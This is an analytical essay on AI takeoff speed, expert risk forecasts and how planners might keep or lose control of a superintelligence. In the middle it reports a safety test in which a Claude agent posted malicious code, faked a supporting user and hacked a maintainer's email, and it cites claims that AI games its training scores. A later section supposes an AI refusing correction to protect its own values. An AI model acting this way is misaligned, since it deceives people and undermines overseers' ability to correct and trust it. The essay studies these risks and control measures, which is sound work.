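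Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has written of AI improving itself to superintelligence within weeks. At that speed, people could not learn from small failures in the way Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and MIRI would be right that they get no second attempt. Governments that wanted a ban would have to agree on it before takeoff began. Nobody would have time to check Bentham's Bulldog's six conditions for a handoff. If takeoff lasted decades, it would be much more realistic for people to correct mistakes repeatedly, and their gradual loss of bargaining power might be the greater danger.

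### Why a superintelligence might have to wait

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that people would often have more time than fast-takeoff stories suggest, because knowing which experiment to run doesn't make it finish sooner. A chemist with a brilliant idea for a drug still needs days or weeks to make it, weeks or months to test it for toxicity, and years for clinical trials. Luuk also points out that Archimedes was probably as clever as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the measurements and mathematics that others built up over the next two thousand years.

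Luuk gives an AI three scores between 0 and 1. I is its intelligence, meaning how well it picks ideas worth testing. K is its useful knowledge, and C is its access, meaning what it is able and allowed to do. Its impact is IKC + KC + C. If the grid AI scores 0.5 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.1 for access, its impact is 0.175. Doubling its intelligence raises its impact to only 0.2, while doubling its access instead raises it to 0.35.

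Luuk presents the formula as a way to keep track of the three factors, not as a measured law. Luuk put access into every term, so the formula can't prove that access matters most. But it shows why a very intelligent AI with no access would have little effect, and why a dictator of ordinary ability can do enormous harm.

### The formula for the speed advantage

To work out how much faster a superintelligence would make discoveries, Luuk imagines two agents choosing from the same pool of untested ideas, a share r of which would work. An agent with skill b picks the best idea with probability b, and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of picking an idea that works is therefore b + (1 - b)r. If b1 is the superintelligence's skill and b2 is the other agent's, the superintelligence's speed advantage is:

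M = [b1 + (1 - b1)r] / [b2 + (1 - b2)r]

Luuk sets the superintelligence's skill at 0.9 and the ordinary agent's at 0.1. If one idea in ten works, their chances of picking a working idea are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence is about 4.8 times as fast.

| Share of ideas that work (r) | Superintelligence's chance | Ordinary agent's chance | Speed advantage (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
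| 50% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The advantage can't exceed nine, however hard the problem is, and it grows only because the ordinary agent does worse. The superintelligence's own chance falls slightly from row to row, so a large advantage over people doesn't mean rapid progress. If each test takes a week and one idea in ten works, the ordinary agent makes a discovery every 5.3 weeks on average and the superintelligence every 1.1 weeks. Even an agent that always chose perfectly would need a week per discovery.

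### What the simulations found

Luuk tested this with simulated agents searching through 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after making others. In the harder scenarios, the agents started with a tenth of the knowledge, and there were nine worthless ideas for every real candidate. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. In some runs, ten important steps also needed authorisation, which made each take 20 times as long with digital tests and five times as long with physical ones.

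| Scenario | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligence's time | Perfect chooser's time | Superintelligence's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Authorisation slowed the superintelligence proportionally far more than the ordinary agent. In the digital case, it made the ordinary agent take 1.6 times as long and the superintelligence 4.9 times as long. An equal wait lengthens a faster agent's task by a larger proportion, so it reduces the faster agent's relative speed advantage.

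Still, the superintelligence that had to wait for authorisation finished in 51.5 units, well before the ordinary agent that didn't have to wait. For people trying to respond, the time the superintelligence takes matters more than its lead.

Luuk doesn't say how long a unit of time is. If a physical test takes a month, a perfect chooser needs about nine months in the physical case and less than three days in the digital one. If a physical test takes an hour, the chooser needs about nine hours in the physical case. The simulations therefore show that slow tests slow progress, but they can't show how much time people would have.

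### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and nobody has measured people's skill at picking ideas on this scale. Luuk also tried much less skilled agents, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000. In the physical case without authorisation, the superintelligence finished 55 and 82 times sooner than these agents, respectively. So the model limits the superintelligence's advantage, but the limit could be very high.

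The minimum time for a perfect chooser is a more useful result because it doesn't depend on how clever people are, but it assumes that agents test one idea at a time. Suppose a project needs ten discoveries, each test takes a month and one idea in ten works. A team that tests one randomly chosen idea at a time will need about 100 months. If 100 laboratories each test a different idea, they will almost certainly make a discovery every month and finish in ten months. If the longest sequence in which each discovery depends on the one before is only four discoveries long, enough laboratories could finish in about four months.

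Luuk accepts that parallel experiments would allow more tests, but says that each test would take just as long and some would still have to be done in order. Many copies of an AI would face the same limit. A thousand copies could design a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but would then have to wait to use the same few laboratories. Luuk adds that running many experiments in parallel needs money, equipment and permission, which people can refuse to give.

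Better simulation would make more difference, because it could replace physical tests with digital ones. Luuk assumes that a test always takes the same time, and calls this the model's strongest assumption. Luuk defends it by arguing that somebody would first have to check the simulation against real experiments. Suppose that check takes ten physical tests of 100 units each, and each simulated test then takes one unit. A project that needs nine tests would gain nothing, because it could finish them physically in 900 units. But a project that needs 100 tests would take 1,100 units instead of 10,000.

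Luuk also concedes that the protection is weaker for tasks done entirely on computers, such as breaking into networks or moving money. This concession is important because developers improve AI mostly by writing and running code. AI might therefore go through takeoff at closer to digital speed, and only then face the delays of the physical world.

For this reason, Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", so that the most dangerous digital actions would need a physical key, a second person or a compulsory wait. Luuk acknowledges that companies have a commercial reason to remove such delays. Luuk also accepts that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and use, limits on access would be futile and only alignment would be left to protect people. But the AI would have to find the flaw, get what it needed to exploit it and act before anyone responded. Whether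 it could do all that depends on the particular system, so engineers can affect the outcome.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If this pace continued for another year, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the old pace, that would take almost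 two years.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, and that they have clearer instructions and measures of success than real work. The task times are also closer to what a new employee would need than to what someone who knows the project well would need.

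The exact time horizons are uncertain, but the trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalyzing the data changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, though one plausible kind of error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

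However, multiplying AI's time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, which took place above 30 minutes.

The more serious doubt is whether these gains carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those that companies measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed the same, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which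 would lengthen the delay.

Models are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### AI that does AI research

Progress could speed up further if AI took over the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work but did none of it entirely by itself. Claude models also did the rating, so the rise is more informative than the exact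 percentage.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI's help makes AI improve faster, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

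Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays the same, people have to do four times as much work to find improvements twice as fast, and nine times as much to find them three times as fast. Allowing for further complications, Cotra guesses that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

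This partly supports Luuk, because it suggests that a shortage of experiments is already preventing most of the gain. But the remaining gain is large. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Other evidence suggests that AI can't yet replace human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

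These findings are compatible if AI currently speeds up the testing of ideas much more than it improves the choice of ideas. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), fits this explanation. Participants had to make a program run faster, and those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The goal was fixed, so participants didn't have to decide what was worth doing. Luuk's model instead assumes that intelligence improves the choice of ideas and leaves the time per test unchanged. At least for software, the current acceleration may come from faster testing, which his model rules out.

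### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

AI could soon do all AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson judges that METR's findings make full automation likely to come sooner, but are only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still become a serious obstacle later.

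Suppose the first generation of AI after full automation takes 12 months to build. If each later generation takes 70% as long as the one before, ten generations take 39 months, and the tenth takes about two weeks. If each instead takes 10% longer than the one before, because good ideas become harder to find, ten generations take almost 16 years.

The city's engineers, who need 14 weeks to deal with a problem, could keep up with the first three generations in the accelerating case. The fifth would arrive less than 13 weeks after the fourth, before they had finished fixing it. Everything would have seemed manageable for about two and a half years.

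People may also be slow to notice the acceleration. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came 16 weeks after 15 July, about as long as time horizons now take to double.

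### What would show which side is right

Several observations would make one side's view more likely:

| What to watch | Sign of a fast takeoff | Sign of a slower one |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress, after allowing for growth in computing power | It keeps accelerating | It levels off at about twice the old pace |
| Models' attempts to match new human training methods | They match or beat them | They stay far behind |
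| Task lengths in real work | They catch up with benchmarks | They fall further behind |
| Experiments in medicine and engineering | Simulations replace most of them | They still take months or years |
| Authorisation checks in realistic attack exercises | AI agents get around them quickly | AI agents have to wait |

The first three rows concern how soon superintelligence might arrive, and the last two concern how quickly it could act once it arrived. One could easily be fast and the other slow. If AI research accelerated but laboratories and locks still caused delays, people might suddenly face a superintelligence but still have months before it could do anything drastic in the physical world. They would have those months only if they had put the locks in place beforehand.

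Acting faster would help less than one might expect. Suppose the city's engineers agreed on remedies in advance and cut their response time from 14 weeks to two. In the accelerating example, they could keep up with nine generations instead of three, but this would delay the first generation they couldn't fix in time by only about eight and a half months.

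## What historical precedents and expert forecasts can show

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving, but nobody can test whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, because none exists. Planners have to rely partly on similar past cases and partly on expert judgement.

### Apes, conquerors and experts

Writers on the subject keep returning to a few precedents, and none of them matches the case of a superintelligence in every respect.

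| | Humans and other apes | Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru | Owners and the experts they employ | People and a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in ability | Very large | Large in weapons, none in intelligence | Large, but only in one field | Very large in nearly every field |
| Did the weaker side create the stronger? | No | No | No, but it hires them and sets their terms | Yes |
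| Shared interests | Few | Few | Many | Depends on the AI's training |
| Law to appeal to | None | None that the invaders respected | Courts and police | Only if someone can enforce it |

Geoffrey Hinton pointed out in Toronto in November 2026 that nature has few examples of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one (reported in Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide which forests the chimpanzees keep. The mountain gorilla population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand only because people chose to protect the gorillas.

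However, apes had no part in making humans, whereas people build AI and start out able to choose what it will care about, test it in invented situations and cut off its electricity. The apes' history is therefore a fair warning about what happens to a much less able party once it has lost its influence, but poor evidence that people will lose theirs.

The Spanish conquests show that a small force can conquer a much larger society without being more intelligent. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Hernán Cortés had begun the conquest of Mexico with about 500 men, and was helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. An AI could also look for human allies, and might find some among rival companies and governments.

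People remember these expeditions because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. An AI would also at first depend on chips and power stations that belong to its overseers, whereas Cortés could live off the land.

Cortés's dealings with his own side may be the closer parallel. The governor of Cuba, who had commissioned him, tried to dismiss him before he sailed, and later sent Narváez to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited most of his men. The governor had the authority to give these orders, but by then Cortés was out of reach and had more to offer the soldiers.

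*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a strategy paper that also uses the conquistadors, but to make a different point. It compares them to a country with the only superintelligence, and the Aztecs to that country's rivals. The comparison assumes that the AI obeys its country. Whether the AI's operators could keep control of it is what divides people who expect one country to dominate the world from people who expect extinction, so the comparison can't settle that question.

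The most reassuring precedent is the control that owners and elected bodies have over people with more expertise or force. Hospital trustees direct surgeons, and elected governments command armies that could overthrow them. But surgeons and soldiers are humans who want their wages, fear prison and disagree with one another. Their advantage is also limited to one field, and some armies have seized power despite these constraints.

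Legal authority can also fail when everyone involved is human and nobody breaks the law. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't keep him out because the company depended on people who wanted him back.

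Counting precedents doesn't give a probability that humans will stay in control, because the result depends on which cases one counts. No species has governed a more intelligent one, but people have kept control of nearly every machine they have built. The rows of the table are more useful than a count because they cover things people can still influence, such as how an AI is trained and whether anyone can enforce the law against it.

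### What ants could ask for

In all these cases the stronger party might refuse to cooperate. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, assumes in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that the stronger party would cooperate, and asks whether that would be enough. The paper tells its story through the memoirs of imagined humans who do whatever ants want, as the ants themselves understand it.

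In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could ask them to, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, they don't know what to do. In another, the humans have identified a deadly fungus but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain infection.

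More freedom brings other problems. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up anteater farms to release the animals beside the colonies and kill them there. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In the last memoir, a council works out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand, and decides to send some ants through space at close to the speed of light. The council's method resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the options would no longer be the same sort of creature.

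The humans in these stories never rebel, and the restrictions on them work, but the ants still die of a disease the humans might have cured. Limiting an AI to advice or to familiar actions might cause people a similar loss, which they would never notice because they couldn't imagine what they were missing.

But people are better placed than ants, because they can ask for explanations and can want something without knowing how to get it. A medieval king with an infected wound could have asked to get well without knowing about penicillin. Conitzer considers whether a superintelligence might be close enough to people for them to follow it with effort and help, but isn't confident that it would be, because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Conitzer also accepts that some methods may fail across such a wide gap but work on less advanced AI. The difficulty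 seems greatest for choices so unfamiliar that no existing goal applies to them, as with the ants and the spaceship.

### What surveys have found

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers have since described AI behaviour that undermines control. It counts both AI actively resisting control and people passively giving it up as loss of control, a distinction that few surveys make.

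In 2023, AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers and asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Ten people who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 69% would produce the same median and mean. Presenting 5% as the view of researchers in general hides that some consider the danger negligible and others think it more likely than not.

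The survey question also isn't quite about control, because people could lose control and live comfortably, or die in a war fought with obedient AI. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, most didn't seem preoccupied with the end of the world. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

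The answers also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most.

A survey of national security practitioners came closer to the question of control. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. The sample was small, at 111 people. In the institute's discussion of the results, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker described respondents as "very confident" that this would happen, which is hard to reconcile with only a third expecting it.

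The most careful recent forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

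| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superintelligence belongs in the second row, so a planner concerned with it should start from the higher figures. Those figures still exclude any loss of control that kills fewer people, including the peaceful drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

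*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. In almost all of the answers, loss of control was the most likely cause. These answers add little evidence because the models were trained on human writing, probably including articles about the surveys.

### Warnings from individual researchers

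Some researchers who work on these systems give much higher or more urgent estimates. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November, speaking alongside Hinton in Toronto, he said he saw a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years.

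Christiano's reason, as Field reports it, is that training rewards AI for high scores, which isn't the same as helping people, and AI is learning to game the scoring. His example came from a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a site where programmers share their work, created a fake user to vouch for it, and hacked the email of the project's maintainer.

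This is good evidence that an AI will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. A takeover would also require AI to gain enormous power and keep it while people tried to take it back. Christiano's argument therefore supports the claim that AI might turn against its overseers better than the claim that it would win within three years. He also gave no probability, and listeners could take "high" to mean anything from 10% to 90%.

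Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but said his company was trying its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

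Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same each year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year and 70% over three years is about 33% a year, so people who agree that the risk is serious can disagree about its size by a factor of about 30.

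These researchers know the systems well, but some probably went into safety research because they were already worried. A broader group of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). It warns of a "real risk" that AI will develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories give no probability, but self-interest is unlikely to explain their warning, since they are asking for the means to slow their own industry.

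Concern about the pace of AI development extends beyond company staff. More than half the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

### Where optimists and pessimists part

Experts with access to much the same evidence might disagree because they want different outcomes or expect different ones. To find out which, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers have appeared. The study used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where they first conflicted.

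About 40% of these basic conflicts were over cause and effect, such as whether good AI could stop bad AI. Another 26% were over forecasts, 19% over present facts and only 11% over values. Facts made up nearly 39% of the premises, so the two sides cited facts more than they disagreed about them.

Koçak and colleagues compare Roman Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks people exaggerate the danger. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI, much like a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster gives no second chance. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

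The analysis is limited because podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts and speakers often leave their values unstated. The researchers had the models fill in the missing values, and two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled arguments without reservation. A separate project, in which opposing experts spent months discussing their differences, also found that these stemmed mainly from different forecasts and different views of cause and effect. But values matter more in some other disputes about control. For example, Bentham's Bulldog and the critics of a handoff disagree partly about whether human rule is worth keeping.

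The result is fairly encouraging for planners, because evidence can change people's minds about cause and effect more easily than about values. Some of that evidence already exists. Ten of the optimistic guests argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. That claim is much harder to defend now that AI does a large share of AI research. Other optimists argued that AI would have no drive to harm people because it is designed, not evolved, and faster progress doesn't refute that argument.

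### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have sometimes been too cautious about AI's abilities. In an earlier round of questions, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

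But forecasts aren't always too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, underestimated only revenue, and overestimated public attention to AI.

A planner can allow for underestimates of AI progress to some extent. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. With the panel's figures, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the expert has underestimated AI progress and the chance of rapid progress is really 75%, the risk rises to 8%.

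But this corrects only the estimate of speed. Nobody has checked the panel's figure of 10% for a world with rapid progress, and it could be far too low or too high. Someone who predicts test scores well may still be bad at predicting whether people will react in time.

Forecasts of disaster are also hard to score. If a planner thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a decade, ten years without a disaster should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to about 48%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99). Such a decade would therefore be weak evidence against Hubinger's forecast. Williams's forecast is easier to test. If the planner thought 70% and 1% over three years equally likely, three years without a disaster, regulation or a slowdown would cut the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 23%.

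Forecasters could build a track record sooner by predicting smaller events. The panel's median expert sees a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, say 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. Forecasters could make similar predictions about control itself, such as whether an AI agent will keep running for a week after its owners try to shut it down.

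## How plans change with the chance that control will fail

No forecast is good enough to settle whether people will keep control of a superintelligence, so a plan has to allow for both possibilities. Planners then treat human control as an assumption with a probability, as engineers do when they assume a flood wall will hold.

A planner can make two mistakes. One is to rely on control that then fails. If a city spends its whole safety budget on restricting the AI that runs its power grid, and nothing on shaping the AI's goals, it has no protection once the AI gets past the restrictions. The other is to give up control that people could have kept. A council might decide that AI will eventually run everything, and give up control of the grid while its engineers could still manage it.

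### What a fallback is worth

One fallback is to make AI care about people even when nobody can command it. Suppose a future in which people keep control is worth 1 and a future in which they lose it is worth 0.1. The fallback raises the second value to 0.3 but lowers the first to 0.95, perhaps because it takes researchers away from other work.

If p is the chance of keeping control, relying on control alone has an expected value of p + 0.1(1 - p), and adding the fallback changes that to 0.95p + 0.3(1 - p). The two are equal when p is 80%, and adding the fallback is better whenever p is lower.

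A third choice is to hand power to AI deliberately, while people can still set the terms. Suppose that is worth 0.6.

| Chance of keeping control | Control alone | Control with the fallback | Deliberate handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.885 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.73 | 0.755 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.495 | 0.6 |

The handoff is the best choice only when the chance of keeping control is below about 46%. Between 46% and 80%, the best choice is to try to keep control and also prepare the fallback. Doubt about keeping control is therefore a much better reason to prepare the fallback than to choose the handoff.

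The value of a handoff is the easiest number here to dispute. Bentham's Bulldog would put it much higher than 0.6, at least for AI that met the six conditions. MIRI would put it near zero for any AI that people could build today. If it were 0.3 or less, a handoff would never be the best choice.

The 80% threshold also depends on how much the fallback helps if control fails and how much it hurts if control holds. If it improves the outcome by G in the first case and reduces it by C in the second, it is worth including whenever p, the probability that control holds, is below G / (G + C).

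| Gain if control fails (G) | Cost if control holds (C) | The fallback pays when the chance of keeping control is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 29% |

Only the ratio of gain (G) to cost (C) matters. A planner who expects an AI to lose its concern for people as it rewrites itself should use a small G, and might skip the fallback even with serious doubts about control. Nobody has measured G or C, but people who disagree about the fallback can at least work out whether they disagree about p, G or C.

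### When the fallback weakens control

The calculation so far assumes that the fallback doesn't affect the chance of keeping control, but it might lower that chance, because an AI with firm values of its own has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them. If the grid AI cares deeply about keeping hospitals running, it may refuse an order to cut one off. That is good when the order is a mistake, but the AI may also refuse when the engineers have a good reason that it doesn't know about.

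Even a small conflict between the fallback and control matters a good deal. If the fallback lowers the chance of keeping control by five percentage points, it is worthwhile only when that chance would otherwise have been below 67%, instead of 80%. If it lowers the chance by ten points, the threshold falls to 54%.

But the fallback could also raise the chance of keeping control, because an AI that cares about people has less reason to try to defeat the controls. If the increase were five percentage points, the fallback would be worthwhile whenever the chance of control was below 93%. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the AI also values accepting correction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for both good values and acceptance of oversight, and the company treats each as insurance in case it fails to instil the other. This is reasonable if the two failures are independent,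 but a single flaw in training could easily cause both.

### Expecting failure can help cause it

The chance of keeping control also depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

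Suppose full effort gives people a 70% chance of keeping control and half that effort gives them 50%. A government that expects 70% and works at full effort will have an accurate forecast. So will a government that expects 50% and therefore moves half its effort elsewhere, but acting on that forecast lowers the chance of keeping control by 20 percentage points. Overconfidence can do similar damage, since a government that is sure of keeping control may neglect the necessary safeguards.

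In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if Amodei is right. The criticism is fair, because effort can lower the risk and still leave it unacceptably high, so a planner needs to know how much difference effort makes.

### Deterrence

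*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a strategy that needs no estimate of whether control would hold. It argues that a country has good reason to stop a rival from racing to build a superintelligence in either case, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't.

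The three authors therefore expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power knows that others will sabotage any bid it makes for superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. The authors also recommend controls to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and investment to keep their own country competitive.

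Deterrence could prevent a reckless race, but it works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time. A large new data centre is easy to spot, but there may be no outward sign that a company has started a takeoff by letting its AI take over more and more of its research. If the takeoff lasted weeks, rivals might learn of it too late. Deterrence also only delays the danger, so people still need a plan for using the extra time.

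### Keeping control until AI can take over the work

Another answer to doubts about control is to rely on it for a shorter time, so that nobody ever has to control an untrustworthy superintelligence. In a staged plan, people first build AI of roughly human ability and control it with access limits and monitoring. They use it to research alignment until they can build a successor they have good grounds to trust, then leave the harder work to that successor.

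OpenAI has adopted something close to the first stages. In September 2026, it wrote in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that its first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself.

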